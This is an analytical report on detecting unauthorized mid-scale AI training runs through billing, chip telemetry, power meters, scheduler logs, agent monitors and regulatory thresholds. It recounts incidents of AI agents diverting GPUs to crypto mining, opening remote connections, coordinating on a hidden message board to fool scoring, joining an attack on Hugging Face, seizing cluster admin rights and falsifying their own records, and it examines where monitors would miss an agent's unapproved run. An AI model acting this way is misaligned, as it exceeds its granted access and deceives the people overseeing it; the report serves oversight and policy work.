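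The precedent is most encouraging for an AI that acts without permission, because something close to this has happened. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes a team that was training an AI agent called ROME on rented servers when Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach the company's internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfigured server or an outside attacker. But the violations kept returning at irregular intervals, and the team found from its own logs that they coincided with the agent using tools and running code. The agent had diverted some of the team's GPUs to mining, although this was not part of any task.

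This account comes from the developers of the system, and nobody outside appears to have checked it. If it is accurate, the provider noticed the problem before the developers did, because its firewall flagged suspicious network traffic. The developers saw no sign of trouble in their training curves, and neither the bill nor the chip-hours would have changed, because they were already paying for those GPUs. A firewall like this one would be poor at detecting an unauthorized training run that stayed on the same servers.

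## Telling training apart from other work

Bills and firewall alerts can't show whether a customer that uses its own chips steadily is training a model, but hardware readings might. Training makes chips draw power and use memory in a recognizable pattern. In two 2026 experiments, this pattern distinguished training from other work 97% to 98% of the time. Neither experiment used more than eight chips at once, and most of the training this method would find is lawful and ordinary.

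### The physical signs of training

A training program repeats the same step up to millions of times. Each step has a forward pass (making predictions about a batch of text), a backward pass (working out how to change the model's parameters) and an optimizer update (changing them). Inference, which means running a finished model, needs only the forward pass. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) points out that training therefore takes about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text.

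The optimizer update is the clearest sign of training, according to *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026). During this step, which inference doesn't have, the chip probably spends more time moving data in and out of memory than calculating, so its power use drops briefly.

When a training run uses many chips, the chips have to exchange results before the next step can begin. They all wait for the slowest one, so their power use rises and falls together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this cycle using figures from published measurements. The cycle repeats about once a second. Heavy calculation fills 55% to 80% of each cycle, and power drops by about 30% while the chips communicate.

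Inference usually lacks this rhythm because a chatbot's servers constantly add new requests and drop finished ones. A training run also keeps its chips busy day and night until it ends, while a chatbot's load tends to rise and fall with how many people are using it. Ansari cites BLOOM, an open language model that used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, but warns that power use alone can't distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

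A snapshot of the chip's activity isn't enough either. Rahman and Tajdari examined 286 difficult cases of non-training work, and 101 of them had a ratio of calculation to memory traffic in the same range as training. Reading a long prompt, for example, takes a lot of calculation and can look much like training. Classifiers therefore depend heavily on how the readings change over time.

### The 95% figure

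Ansari's April 2026 survey reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy. This claim is based on recordings from the MIT Supercloud, a university computing cluster, and overstates what the researchers tested.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) published the recordings in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*. They labeled 3,430 jobs and provided 60-second samples of seven readings from each chip, including its power, temperature and memory use. Their best method correctly classified 93% of samples from the middle of a job but only 83% from the first minute, perhaps because most jobs begin by loading data similarly. The 95% figure probably comes from a follow-up, *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (2022), which exceeded that accuracy on the same data.

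But all 3,430 jobs were training neural networks, and the task was to identify which of 26 networks each job was training. The scores therefore don't show how well a classifier can tell training from running a chatbot or a weather model. They do show that routine readings contain a lot of information about a job. Tang and colleagues wanted to use that information to help operators run their clusters more efficiently, not to monitor customers.

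### Tests on single chips and servers

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether an overseer could tell if a chip is training a model or doing something else. Their classifier uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip is. Taking these readings once a second doesn't slow the job down. The classifier needs no access to the customer's code, data or model. Another team's method for recognizing types of inference uses much more detailed readings, which add 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time.

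Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training runs, some for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Another 352 were inference, mostly with language models, and the remaining 185 included scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle chips.

The classifier divides the readings into overlapping 30-second windows and classifies each one separately. It was right 98.2% of the time, recognizing 98.90% of the training windows and wrongly flagging 3.06% of the others as training. Five-second windows worked almost as well. The classifier was also at least 99% accurate on each chip model left out of the data it learned from.

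The researchers disguised nearly half of the training runs (421). Disguising a run can lower a classifier's accuracy, and it usually requires extra computing.

Rahman and Tajdari also report 100% accuracy on new, undisguised work when the classifier was trained on data from the same chip model. This is hard to reconcile with the 3.06% false alarm rate, because they disguised only training runs, so every false alarm came from undisguised work. The two figures may measure different things, such as whole runs and single windows.

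Gargiulo and Kulp measured one H200 chip from the outside by clamping a current probe around its power cables. They recorded 930 traces of five seconds each. The traces covered 17 open-weight models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each doing inference and three kinds of training, and 25 non-AI workloads, counting an idle chip as one.

The classifier sorted the probe's traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. The probe took ten million readings a second, but the classifier did almost as well with 256 times fewer, so a cheaper instrument might be enough. An auditor can own such a probe, and the operator's software can't falsify its readings, but someone has to attach it to the machine and probably keep watch on site.

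Gargiulo and Kulp used a single device and made sure that every training trace contained at least one complete optimizer update, the clearest sign of training. A real training step can last longer than five seconds, in which case some five-second traces would miss the update.

### A power meter for the whole building

Putting one meter on a data center's power supply would be far simpler than putting a probe on every chip. Kimpson and colleagues tested this idea on simulated data because they had no measurements from a real data center. Their detector finds the regular rhythm of training steps and tracks it as it drifts, using a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave research. The rhythm can drift because one slow chip or a temperature change can alter the pace of an entire run.

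When the simulated operator did not try to hide the training, the detector found at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A simpler test that looked for a fixed rhythm found 98% of runs with a steady pace but only 23% of those whose pace drifted moderately. A fairly ordinary meter is enough, as long as it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second.

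A 1% false-alarm rate for five-minute recordings means about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues avoided most of them by combining each day's results. This left three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days when the data center mainly ran inference.

A real data center might produce more false alarms than the simulation did. The rhythm shows only that something in the building repeats regularly. Some lawful inference also does this, such as when a company runs a long list of test questions through a model in equal batches. A chip's power controls can also produce a regular signal. The simulation of inference is less reliable than that of training, because Kimpson and colleagues had to design it themselves and have not compared it with real measurements.

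A power meter would not show the size of the run either. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power use alone is a poor measure of how much computing took place.

### Checking work against a declaration

An overseer could also check whether a chip is doing its declared work, without having to recognize training. In Kimpson (2026), *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, the operator declares what a chip will do, the overseer records the chip's current during that work, and software later flags any current that looks different. The software needs no examples of training runs.

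Kimpson tested this on one H200 with a small model of 168 million parameters, using 23.4 hours of recordings. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. On the test day, the monitor caught all 188 training episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of that time, so the true rate during inference could be as high as six false alarms an hour.

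The recordings of declared work also have to be thorough. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor raised an alarm almost constantly while the chip was idle. When he used recordings from a single day, an average of 29% of the same work on other days looked suspicious.

An alarm means only that the work was not on the list of declared work. Test programs unrelated to AI, such as plain matrix multiplication, kept the monitor in alarm almost the whole time. The monitor is useful for a data center whose operator has promised to run only inference, but much less useful for a cloud company, whose customers constantly change what they run and often train models lawfully. If training is on the list, the monitor may not raise an alarm when someone trains a student model.

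Kimpson's recordings also provide an independent check on the classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp published. One classifier labeled all the prompt reading as training, and the other labeled only 2.4% of it as training. Some companies have servers that do little except read prompts, and the first classifier might flag those servers around the clock.

### How well the tests match student runs

| Method | Hardware tested | What it detects | Result without disguise |
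|---|---|---|---|
| Nine chip readings | 1 to 8 chips | Training | 98.2% accuracy, with disguised runs included |
| Current probe | 1 chip | Training, inference or non-AI work | 97% accuracy |
| Building power meter | None (simulated) | A dominant training run | At least 96% found, with 1% false alarms |
| Comparison with declared work | 1 chip | Undeclared work | One false alarm in 8.8 hours, mostly idle |

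The fine-tuned student is the closest match to these experiments. It needs one server with eight chips, the largest setup that Rahman and Tajdari tested, and their collection included fine-tuning and models of similar size. The main difference is that the student's run would be much longer. Their typical run lasted only a few minutes, and their whole collection amounts to about 117 GPU-hours, less than a fifth of what the student needs. A real run also stops to save its progress, test the model and recover from crashes. These interruptions may produce a few unusual windows, but they shouldn't matter much because a classifier would have thousands of windows to work with.

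The small student needs 32 servers and the large one needs 128, but none of these studies measured a training run on more than one server. Rahman and Tajdari expect training across several servers to remain distinctive because the chips have to communicate so much. That seems likely, and a provider could also check whether many servers show the same pattern at the same time.

A building's power meter is poorly suited to detecting any of the three students' training runs. In the simulation, one job used 90% of the AI computing power, while four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs shared the rest, so each used a little over 1%. Kimpson and colleagues treated these smaller runs as background and set the detector's threshold so that it would normally ignore them. Removing the smaller runs from the comparison changed the detection rate by no more than two percentage points.

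In a cluster as large as CoreWeave's, a detector designed to find one dominant run could easily miss both the small and the large student. It would be more likely to detect the large student in a small data center such as E2E's, where that run could take up almost half of the chips. Meters on individual racks would also help, because each would measure fewer jobs at once.

The time each training step takes also affects detection. If each step processes 4 million tokens, which is plausible for models of this size, the small student takes a step about every 1.9 seconds and the large student every 4.1 seconds. Kimpson and colleagues looked for cycles of 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, so an overseer interested in mid-scale runs would also need to search for slower cycles, which takes longer recordings.

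Student projects also involve a lot of inference, such as generating the training data, which dominated the MedPsy project and which a classifier would correctly label as inference. On that project's 32-chip jobs, the 100 GPU-hours of fine-tuning take only about three hours, so a provider that checked each account once a day could miss the fine-tuning. Many students are also trained with reinforcement learning, which neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp list among their ordinary training runs.

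A classifier that worked reliably on many servers would make billing records more useful. If a provider knew which of an account's billed hours were training, it could estimate a much lower maximum size for any training run by a customer that mostly runs a chatbot. The provider would still have to work out which of those hours belonged to the final run and which to experiments.

### Lawful training and false alarms

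Suppose a provider has 10,000 jobs, of which 2,000 are training runs, and that Rahman and Tajdari's rates apply to whole jobs:

training jobs flagged: 2,000 × 98.90% = 1,978

other jobs flagged: 8,000 × 3.06% ≈ 245

The classifier would very probably flag a training run that an overseer should worry about, but that run would be one of 2,223 flagged jobs.

False alarms are a small part of this problem. Even a perfect classifier would flag 2,000 jobs, only a tenth fewer. The provider could raise the threshold to flag fewer customers who aren't training, but no threshold would separate the one worrying run from the 1,999 ordinary ones. The classifier only detects whether a job is training. Whether that training is a concern depends on what the model is learning, which the overseer can't tell from these readings. For example, when a student model learns from text written by a teacher model, its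 chips do the same calculations as they would with any other text.

The 3.06% rate is also uncertain for whole jobs, because Rahman and Tajdari measured it on 30-second windows. A 22-day job contains about 63,000 such windows. If the errors were random, a provider could nearly eliminate them by flagging only jobs where most windows looked like training. But a classifier may consistently misread the same kind of work, as one of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers did with prompt reading. The rate for whole jobs could be close to zero at one provider and well above 3% at another, depending on what their customers do. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their data included no servers answering many users at once, which is among the most common uses of rented chips.

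A classifier helps more when combined with the size of the order. If each size of rental takes up 1% of the world's chips, as assumed earlier, there would be about 13,000 rentals a year like the small student's and 1,200 like the large one's. If a fifth of them were for training, a classifier with these rates would cut the 13,000 to about 2,900 and the 1,200 to about 270. A regulator could reasonably ask 270 customers what they were training. But customers who rent 1,024 connected chips for two months may be much more likely than others to be training a model. If four fifths of them were, the classifier would cut the 1,200 only to about 960.

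The calculation is very different where a rule bans all training, for instance at a data center that has agreed to run only inference. Every correct flag would then be a violation worth investigating, and false alarms would become the main problem. With 10,000 inference jobs and one hidden training run, the same rates would produce about 306 false alarms and, very probably, one correct flag. Several of these studies were written with such agreements in mind, which helps explain why they focus on recognizing training rather than judging its purpose.

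### Whether providers use classifiers today

None of these studies describes a provider that uses a workload classifier for oversight, and none of the current laws on training compute requires one. Ansari rates the technique as deployable now if the provider cooperates, but that rating doesn't mean anyone has deployed it. Providers do look for cryptocurrency miners, but mostly by other means.

A willing provider could probably start with fairly little new equipment, since some providers already collect readings from individual chips. It would need to test the classifier on its own customers' work and decide what to do about lawful customers the classifier flagged.

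It would also need readings it could trust. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues explain in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) that current chips have no tamper-evident record of how they have been used. Whoever controls the computer that a chip is attached to can reset or falsify its counters. With rented chips, that is usually the provider. When a developer trains on its own machines, it is the developer, so an outsider using the same classifier would have to trust the readings the developer supplied.

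## Runs on the developer's own machines, and who else might notice

A developer that trains on its own machines also keeps the usage records, so outsiders mostly have to ask it about any student run there.

A long-term cloud allocation is only slightly different. The cloud company has verified that its customer is a well-known AI developer that pays its bills. The developer pays for the chips whether or not it uses them, so training a student model on a few hundred of them doesn't change the invoice. If an AI agent started that job without permission, a KYC check would still find nothing wrong, because the account holder is who it claims to be.

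That leaves the developer to find the run in its own records.

### What the developer could see

Large clusters use a job scheduler, a program that decides which chips work on which job. Its log normally records which account submitted a job, how many chips it used, and when it started and ended. For the small student, the log would list 256 chips for 22 days. Unlike a cloud provider, the developer can open the code and see that the job trains a model on another model's answers.

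Developers also tend to divide their chips among teams. A team with 500 chips would soon notice if 256 of them were unavailable, but a team with 10,000 might not. Hardly any team would notice the loss of eight.

Training also leaves files behind. At 16-bit precision, a finished model takes two bytes per parameter, which is 16 gigabytes for the small student, 64 for the fine-tuned one and 140 for the large one. Training programs save copies during the run so they can restart after a crash, and these copies are usually several times larger than the finished model. A developer that searched its storage for model files belonging to no known project could find a student even after the run had ended.

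Monitoring outgoing traffic helps detect a run only if data leaves the cluster. Copying 64 gigabytes to an unfamiliar address might set off an alarm, but training a student model and leaving it on the cluster would not.

These records describe a job but don't show whether anyone approved it. As Anthropic wrote in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), leading AI companies routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. A student model distilled without approval would look much like one of these versions. To tell them apart, the developer would have to match every job to a person who asked for it.

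### How small a student is inside a large laboratory

Based on Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI, for example, would have had at least about 2 million H100 equivalents in May 2026 if it still used at least 10% of the world's supply, which had reached about 20 million.

| | Fine-tuned student | Small student | Large student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 8 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Share of 2 million H100s | 0.0004% | 0.013% | 0.05% |
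| Time the whole fleet would need | about 1 second | 4 minutes | 44 minutes |

The last row is only a size comparison, since nobody would spread a small run over 2 million chips. It suggests that company-wide totals of chip use or power don't help in finding any of these runs, and that someone has to look at individual jobs instead.

There are more and more jobs to look at, partly because AI agents now do much of the work. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its researchers used coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and were running more experiments. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August, on its most-used internal platform alone, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

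Anthropic says a monitor checks every action by these agents before they carry it out. In August the monitor analyzed more than a billion decisions and blocked one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in the month. A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

These figures include only what the monitors caught. Training an unapproved student would begin with steps that are ordinary for a research agent, such as writing a training program and submitting a job. The monitor would have its best chance of catching the run at that point, because the chips could then work for days with few further decisions by the agent. If only the second system flagged the run, it would also have to rank among the week's most serious cases for a person to see it, since people see about one flagged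 transcript in 2,000.

### How unauthorized activity came to light in two incidents

Two well-documented incidents show what has alerted people to unauthorized activity by AI agents. Neither involved an AI training a student.

The larger one ended in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It used a set of tasks called ExploitGym, some of which were impossible by mistake. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied the agents' behavior with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another. Roughly 1,200 of them found an improvised message board and used it to exchange over 70,000 messages and files,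 largely about ways to fool the scoring program. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

The technical report by OpenAI on the incident shows that the company had several earlier warnings:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed or learned | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The activity continued |
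| June 27 | A security tool detected a scan of the internal network | Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and advised that the test could continue |
| July 5 | An alert followed the crash of an internal software service that the agents had taken over | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and resumed cyber tests on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in | Asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
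| July 19 | A security tool detected unusual identity-related requests | Investigated and soon stopped the tests |
| July 20 | Credentials among the agents' files matched ones stolen from Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face and began containing the agents |

Agents posted the first message on May 12, ten weeks before OpenAI connected its agents to the attack. The main breach began on July 11, nine days before OpenAI made that connection. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings, and the dates support this. The security tools raised alarms on June 27 and July 5, but the people who responded underestimated the problem.

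An unapproved student run might not raise such alarms. The alerts came from a network scan, a crashed service and odd identity requests. OpenAI connected them to Hugging Face only because the victim had also noticed the theft. OpenAI doesn't mention any alert about how many chips the agents were using. An agent that trained a student inside its developer's allocation would not need to attack anything, so no outside company would have a reason to complain.

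The cleanup is closer to the problem of finding an unapproved model. By July 23 OpenAI believed it had shut down all work involving the family of experimental models behind most of the attack. But it had missed one version, which had been getting little traffic, and didn't find and shut it down until July 29, even though it knew which models it was looking for.

Reading the agents' records afterwards was also hard. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in computing credits. They had around 1,300 extremely long transcripts and gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had falsified part of the record of its own commands, though only on a small scale.

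A scheduler's log would be better evidence of a training run than an agent's transcript, as long as the agent can't change the log. But an agent might gain enough access to change it. On July 19, some of OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights over a cluster run by Kubernetes, a widely used program that assigns jobs to machines. A developer would therefore need to keep a copy of such logs somewhere the agents can't reach.

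OpenAI has since expanded its use of monitors that read the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but outsiders can't easily check this. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, and staff are expected to pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem in another 30 minutes. That would be fast enough to stop even the fine-tuned student's three-and-a-half-day run before it finished. But the behaviors OpenAI says it monitors for, such as deception, data theft and sabotage, don't explicitly include unapproved training.

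Network traffic also exposed ROME, the agent that diverted its developers' rented GPUs to cryptocurrency mining. The agent also opened a remote-access connection from an Alibaba Cloud server to an outside address, which the developers call the most striking example of its behavior. *Let It Flow* doesn't say how long the violations went on before the team traced them to the agent.

In both cases the public knows what happened because the developers chose to publish it. METR investigated at OpenAI's invitation, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to go further and place outside evaluators inside the company, with access comparable to its employees'. If that access includes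 the scheduler's logs, the evaluators could look for unexplained training runs themselves.

### Chips that no provider rents out

Cloud companies have no record of a developer who buys chips and keeps them on its own premises. The one server used to train the fine-tuned student would draw about 11 kilowatts including cooling, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. The 32 servers used to train the small student would draw around 350 kilowatts. The electricity company would know about a load of that size but would have little reason to connect it with AI.

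Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers, which makes it much easier to track. But he warns that the number of untracked chips matters as well as their share. Even a tiny share can be enough for a mid-scale run. An inventory that accounted for 99.99% of 20 million H100 equivalents would still miss 2,000, nearly twice as many as the large student needs. Smuggled chips may leave no formal records, and governments may refuse to let anyone count the chips in military data centers.

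Sales records are more promising for new chips, because a few factories make nearly all the advanced ones. Barnett thinks following chips from the factory is considerably easier than finding those already sold. A sales record would show who first bought an eight-chip server, but not what they did with it.

### The company that sells access to the teacher

If the teacher is a commercial model, its owner may notice that someone is collecting training data from it, even when the chips that train the student are in a private building.

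In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using its model Claude in this way, in more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies went through resellers, and that one reseller's network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once.

| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says linked the accounts to the company |
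|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Details attached to the requests, which led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Details attached to the requests, which matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Details attached to the requests, technical traces, and timing that matched its public product plans |

A single request could look harmless, but the overall pattern revealed the campaigns. Hundreds of coordinated accounts sent very similar prompts tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and synchronized their traffic.

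Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still active, before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic doesn't say how long any of the campaigns had run before it noticed them.

Anthropic published these conclusions without the underlying data, and it has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying Claude. But OpenAI has also reported the problem, telling a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its restrictions to collect its models' answers, according to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy.

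Judging by the volume of data, the owner of a teacher model could notice a project like the fine-tuned student. DeepSeek trained its own students on about 800,000 examples, over five times the number of exchanges in the smallest campaign that Anthropic caught. But Anthropic can't count the campaigns it missed, so nobody knows how often one of this size goes undetected.

Buying all the text for a student trained from scratch would be much more conspicuous. If each answer were as long as the average example in DeepSeek's set, the small student would need:

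4 trillion tokens ÷ 5,355 tokens per answer ≈ 750 million answers

That is about 45 times as many exchanges as in the three campaigns combined. A developer would more likely train such a student mainly on ordinary text or an open model's output, and buy answers from a better teacher only for the last stage.

The teacher's owner sees the questions and answers but not the training, so it can't tell how large the run is or where it takes place. A cloud provider's records could show both. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators of these campaigns with cloud providers, other AI companies and authorities. If a cloud provider learned from these indicators that a customer was collecting a teacher's answers, it could check the customer's usage records for a run of the right size.

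None of this helps when the developer already has the teacher's weights (its parameters). Someone who has downloaded an open model can run it on their own chips, so no company receives the queries. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

When an AI company distills its own model, it owns the teacher and develops the student, so outsiders don't see those queries either. They also wouldn't see queries from an AI that trains a student inside its developer's allocation, because those would go to the developer's own servers. If the queries took far more computing than the fine-tuning, as in the MedPsy project, the developer could look for the surge in its internal traffic. But at a company like Anthropic, it would have to distinguish that surge from the requests of some 30,000 other agents.

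## Bringing smaller runs into view, and what that would cost

Governments could learn of more mid-scale runs by lowering the legal thresholds, registering small clusters, or having compute providers check more customers and pool their records. Researchers have proposed versions of all these measures. Most would cover the large student and some would cover the small one. Almost none would cover the fine-tuned student, because they don't count the computing used to train its base model and its teacher.

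| Proposal | Fine-tuned student | Small student | Large student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require approval above 10^22 FLOP and ban training above 10^24 | Not covered | Needs approval | Banned |
| Register clusters of more than 16 H100s | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Check the ownership of all customers above 12 million TPP | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Pool providers' records, with a first flag at 10^24 FLOP | Not flagged | Not flagged | Flagged |
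| Collect regional totals twice a year | Not visible | Not visible | Barely visible |
| Count the base model and the teacher too, and register runs above 10^25 FLOP | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

### The lowest thresholds proposed

The strictest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a treaty led by the United States and China that would halt progress toward such AI, potentially for decades. Countries would ban new training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. Other runs above 10^22 FLOP would need approval.

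The large student, at 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, would be illegal, and would still be slightly over the limit if trained on half as many tokens. The small student would need approval. Its developer would have to show officials all the training code and data before starting, and both US and Chinese inspectors would have to approve the run in writing at the data center. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list, so the run could go ahead only if that list included distillation. The fine-tuned student would need no approval, since its compute is a tenth of the approval threshold and a hundredth of the limit on further training.

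Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP because it was slightly below the training compute of models near the frontier in August 2025, and they did not expect models below it to be dangerous with the algorithms of the time. Models trained with 10^22 FLOP had so far seemed harmless. Scher and colleagues call these numbers best guesses and accept that no government is ready to sign such a treaty. A regulator that only wanted to know about risky models would have less reason to set a threshold this low.

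Other proposals set much higher limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for international agreements, four of which include thresholds. MIRI's plan has the lowest ban. Of the other three, one bans training from 10^25 FLOP, and two require licenses from 10^25 and ban training above 10^27. None of the three student models reaches 10^25 if the developer counts only the student's own training.

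One of those plans, Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023), counts more. It adds the base model's training to the total for a fine-tuned model, and the teacher's training to the total for a distilled one. Suppose that R1 is the teacher and that the fine-tuned student's base model took 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP, as in the earlier example:

fine-tuned student: 6.9 × 10^24 + 4.0 × 10^24 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

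The large student would total about 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP, as calculated earlier, and the small one less. The fine-tuned student, the cheapest of the three runs, would then be the only one above Aguirre's registration threshold of 10^25. This makes some sense, because it builds on the most prior computing. But the rule would also cover anyone who spent a few thousand dollars fine-tuning a good open model on another model's answers.

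### How many runs a lower threshold would cover

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses Epoch AI's data to forecast how many models will exceed the EU and US regulatory thresholds of the time. Scher and colleagues give a count for 10^24 FLOP, and Epoch AI gives one for 10^23. The rental costs below are for H100s at the market average of $2.82 an hour.

| Training FLOP | Rent for one run | Models counted | Forecast for the end of 2028 |
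|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | $20,000 | – | – |
| 10^23 | $200,000 | Over 40 released in 2023 | – |
| 10^24 | $2 million | 50 to 100 by mid-2025 | – |
| 10^25 | $20 million | About 30 by April 2025 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 | $200 million | 2 by April 2025 | 45 to 148 |

Only two models exceeded 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and the number grew about twentyfold over the next three years. If Kumar and Manning's assumptions are right, their forecast ranges have a 90% chance of containing the true figure. Their middle estimates are 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26.

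An agency could handle a few hundred models, but these counts leave out most smaller ones. Kumar and Manning rely on a database of notable models. A model can qualify if, for instance, it cost over $1 million to train or has a million monthly users. The large student would qualify on cost if its developer disclosed enough about it, but the small student costs too little and would have to qualify some other way. Kumar and Manning warn that their forecasts are probably too low, especially far below the frontier, because the database leaves out such models.

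The number of customers is harder to estimate and could be far larger. If a fifth of the estimated 13,000 rentals a year like the small student's are for training, a rule requiring providers to report training at this scale would produce about 2,600 reports a year. Many would cover experiments and models that nobody publishes, which adds to the number of reports but is also a good reason to want them.

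### Registering small clusters

A register of chips would avoid the need to add up FLOP. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, anyone with more than 16 H100s' worth of chips in one cluster would have to keep them in a monitored data center. Each country would list its clusters within 120 days, with their locations, chip types and serial numbers where available, and update the list every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals.

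The limit is low enough to make an unregistered mid-scale run slow:

16 chips × 90 days × 24 hours × 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP ≈ 5 × 10^22 FLOP

That is five times the treaty's approval threshold but only about a quarter of what the small student needs. Training the small student on 16 chips would take nearly a year, and training the large one would take over ten. If the chips use 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization, as Scher and colleagues assume, they run two and a half times as fast, and the small student would take less than five months. The limit then offers less protection against a patient developer than it has under the first calculation.

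The eight-chip server for the fine-tuned student would be exempt. The single server that trained Confucius3-Math would be too, even though that run took about 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP if its chips performed like H100s. The Confucius3-Math project would have needed approval, but the authorities would have depended on its developers to ask for it.

Other proposals set higher capacity limits. Koopmanschap and Barten report that a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues would require licenses above 10^17 operations a second, or about 100 H100s. Aguirre's plan would start at 10^18, or about 1,010 H100s. Miotti's limit would cover the small and large students, while Aguirre's would cover only the large one, which exceeds it by 14 chips.

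Any of these limits would create much more work than nuclear inspectors have. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors a little over 700 declared facilities, by Scher and colleagues' count. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts (roughly enough for 10,000 H100s) and 10,000 to 30,000 that draw more than 0.1 megawatts (roughly enough for 100). Somebody would have to check the smaller sites too, even though most of them probably contain few or no AI chips.

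Some owners would not register, and small sites are hard to find. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, a program that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Four sites are a tiny sample, but the result is plausible because large data centers need distinctive cooling equipment, while small ones look like ordinary commercial buildings.

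Sales records could fill part of the gap. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Those chips would be enough to train nearly a thousand large student models at once. Like Barnett, they expect new chips to be easier to track, so a register that began with new chips would be easier to enforce. However, it would miss the existing stock for years.

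### Checking more customers

For rented chips, a government could extend the ownership checks in the November 2026 rule to all customers, including domestic ones. At the current limit of 12 million TPP, the checks would cover the large student. The limit would have to fall to about 4 million TPP to cover the small one.

The cost depends on how thorough the checks are. Suppose that each takes a compliance officer ten hours, and that an officer works 1,800 hours a year:

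| Rentals to check | Rentals a year | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| Like the large student's | 1,200 | 7 |
| Like the small student's | 13,000 | 72 |
| Like the fine-tuned student's | 2.6 million | 14,000 |

The rental counts and the ten hours are assumptions, and providers would need fewer staff because many customers rent repeatedly. But the jump between the last two rows is so large that better estimates are unlikely to change the conclusion. An industry this size seems able to afford thorough checks on 256-chip customers. For eight-chip customers, Egan and Heim's light identity check is probably the most providers could manage.

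After an ownership check, the provider would still have to ask what the customer was doing with the chips, or use a workload classifier.

In GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, Heim and Egan also suggest a less burdensome way to monitor smaller customers. Providers would report twice a year on how much computing customers had contracted in each region. Officials could then notice trends, such as a country outsourcing many small jobs to free its own chips for training.

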